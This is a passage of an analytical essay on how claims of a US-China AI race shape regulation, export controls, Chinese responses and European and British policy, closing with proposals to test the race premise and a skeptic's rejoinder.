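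By this standard, the race claim has succeeded only in part. Officials treat chips as a security matter, and the government now decides which foreign customers a private company may serve. In domestic regulation, senators accepted the threat but voted 99 to 1 against the exceptional measure, a federal block on state AI laws. Several states have since passed such laws. The evidence that the burden of proof has shifted is therefore moderate, and it is clearest in the executive branch and in how sponsors describe their bills. Jay Obernolte promised that even his bill on catastrophic risk would keep America in the lead.

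### What rivals hear

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. They thought it could create a climate of fear in which people neglect the slow, cooperative work that safety requires. It could also start a race. A government that hears its rival vow to dominate AI may decide that waiting is too risky and speed up, which would confirm the rival's own fears.

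International relations scholars call the wider pattern a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The "missile gap" is an example. In the late 1950s many Americans, including John F. Kennedy, believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviets had more long-range missiles than the United States. Other events, including the Cuban missile crisis, also pushed the Soviets to build, so the false alarm was at most one cause of the race that followed.

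A similar sequence may have occurred with AI. In 2024, seven years after Sam Altman warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American one, which Rendall and colleagues quote it as describing as a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A Chinese official who read that recommendation would have had better grounds for a race claim than the Americans had in 2017.

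The most direct evidence that American talk has affected Chinese debate is a single conversation. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released the Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's first line and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument predicts, but it is one unnamed person's impression, relayed secondhand in an article that criticizes the race narrative. It does not show that the plan led China to drop or weaken any rule. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI.

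Abiri finds something like the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, but cautions that policymaking there is opaque and the evidence circumstantial. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft and kept strict controls on content. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software. But Xi had called for China to take the "high ground" in AI as early as 2018, and a government can loosen rules to help its economy without considering the United States.

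Chinese officials also seem to react more to American policies than to American rhetoric. In 2023, the year after Washington restricted chip exports, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' progress. Beijing's complaint in July 2026 was likewise about chip measures. The race claim may therefore influence China mainly through the policies it helps to justify. If so, the export controls that Dario Amodei wanted, to give more time for safety, may also have strengthened China's resolve to catch up.

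Events in 2026 showed that rivals can talk about a race and still negotiate. That spring, Transformer relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just attacked Bernie Sanders's call for cooperation. By late November the two countries had a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It may help them avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it does not oblige either country to slow down.

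This step has the weakest evidence of all. The mechanism is plausible and has precedents, but nobody has shown that American race talk, as opposed to chip controls or China's own ambitions, made Chinese developers go faster.

### Europe and Britain

America's allies also hear the claim, sometimes directly from American officials. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

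Two months later the European Commission published a plan to make the European Union a global leader in AI, stressing the need to become more competitive. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, a delay of a year or more. Supporters of the delay said European companies needed relief from costs that their competitors did not bear. They also pointed out that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

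The European version is closer to Gavin Newsom's worry about companies leaving California than to Lehane's warning about authoritarian AI. Europe's competitors include the United States, and Europe fears falling behind economically. That is a weaker justification, because lost sales are a poor reason to accept a risk of catastrophe. But most of the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring and education, where the possible harm is smaller. The same amendments banned apps that make fake nude images, a ban that took effect in December 2026. As in the US Senate, competition was a better argument against general duties than against protection for identifiable victims.

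Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the same pressures by seeking an agreement among countries. His office announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would propose a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

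The British government's order of priorities resembles the companies' excuse that "we cannot stop alone", though Burnham is at least pursuing the international agreement that the excuse implies is needed. If the G20 agreed to independent checks, a company in any member country would find it harder to say that its rivals faced none. But if the talks dragged on, the hope of an agreement could become a reason to delay a law that Britain could pass by itself.

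### What would break the loop

Governments could interrupt this process at several points, most simply by testing the premise against evidence again. Under the Action Plan, intelligence agencies are already supposed to collect information on foreign AI projects, and a federal center is supposed to assess the state of international competition. If the government published an estimate of the American lead every few months, along with its method, senators could check a witness's claim against that estimate instead of relying on common knowledge. Satellite photographs provided such a check on claims of a missile gap, though too late to prevent the American buildup. An official estimate could also be wrong, or could alarm people when a Chinese model did well.

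Legislators could also put the burden of proof on companies. A law could require a safety test by default and let a company ask for an exemption if it showed, with figures, that the test would meaningfully reduce the country's lead. The company would then have to say how long the delay would be, which Altman did not do in 2025. A law could likewise require exporters to show that a chip sale would not shrink the lead.

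Countries could still adopt the commission's 2021 proposal. Regular talks would give each government a source of information about the other besides its public boasts, and shared methods for checking compliance would make promises to slow down more believable. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China has not clearly joined.

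#### Whether policy follows talk or rivalry

All this assumes that talk about the race affects policy. A skeptic could reply that officials are simply responding to a real rival. In 2017, before most of the speeches and reports described here, China announced its aim of leading the world in AI. It is a military competitor with a large AI industry, and American governments of both parties have restricted its access to chips. On this view, the commission and the Action Plan sound alike because both were written in response to the same rival, and better arguments in hearings would change little.

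Rivalry explains why the race claim is about China and not France, and why it succeeds more easily in chip policy than in consumer protection. It may also explain some of the timing, since lawmakers added chip measures to the defense bill in July 2026, when Chinese models seemed to be catching up.

But other decisions fit this explanation badly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Nobody had had time to study the model, so it can hardly have prompted the decision, yet David Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right, according to Transformer. Congress came closest to banning Blackwell sales in December, when the American lead was growing again and Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal. And in 2021 the commission cited the rivalry with China to argue for public money and regular talks with Beijing, while the 2025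 Action Plan cited it to argue for removing rules. The change of administration explains that difference better than anything China did in those years.
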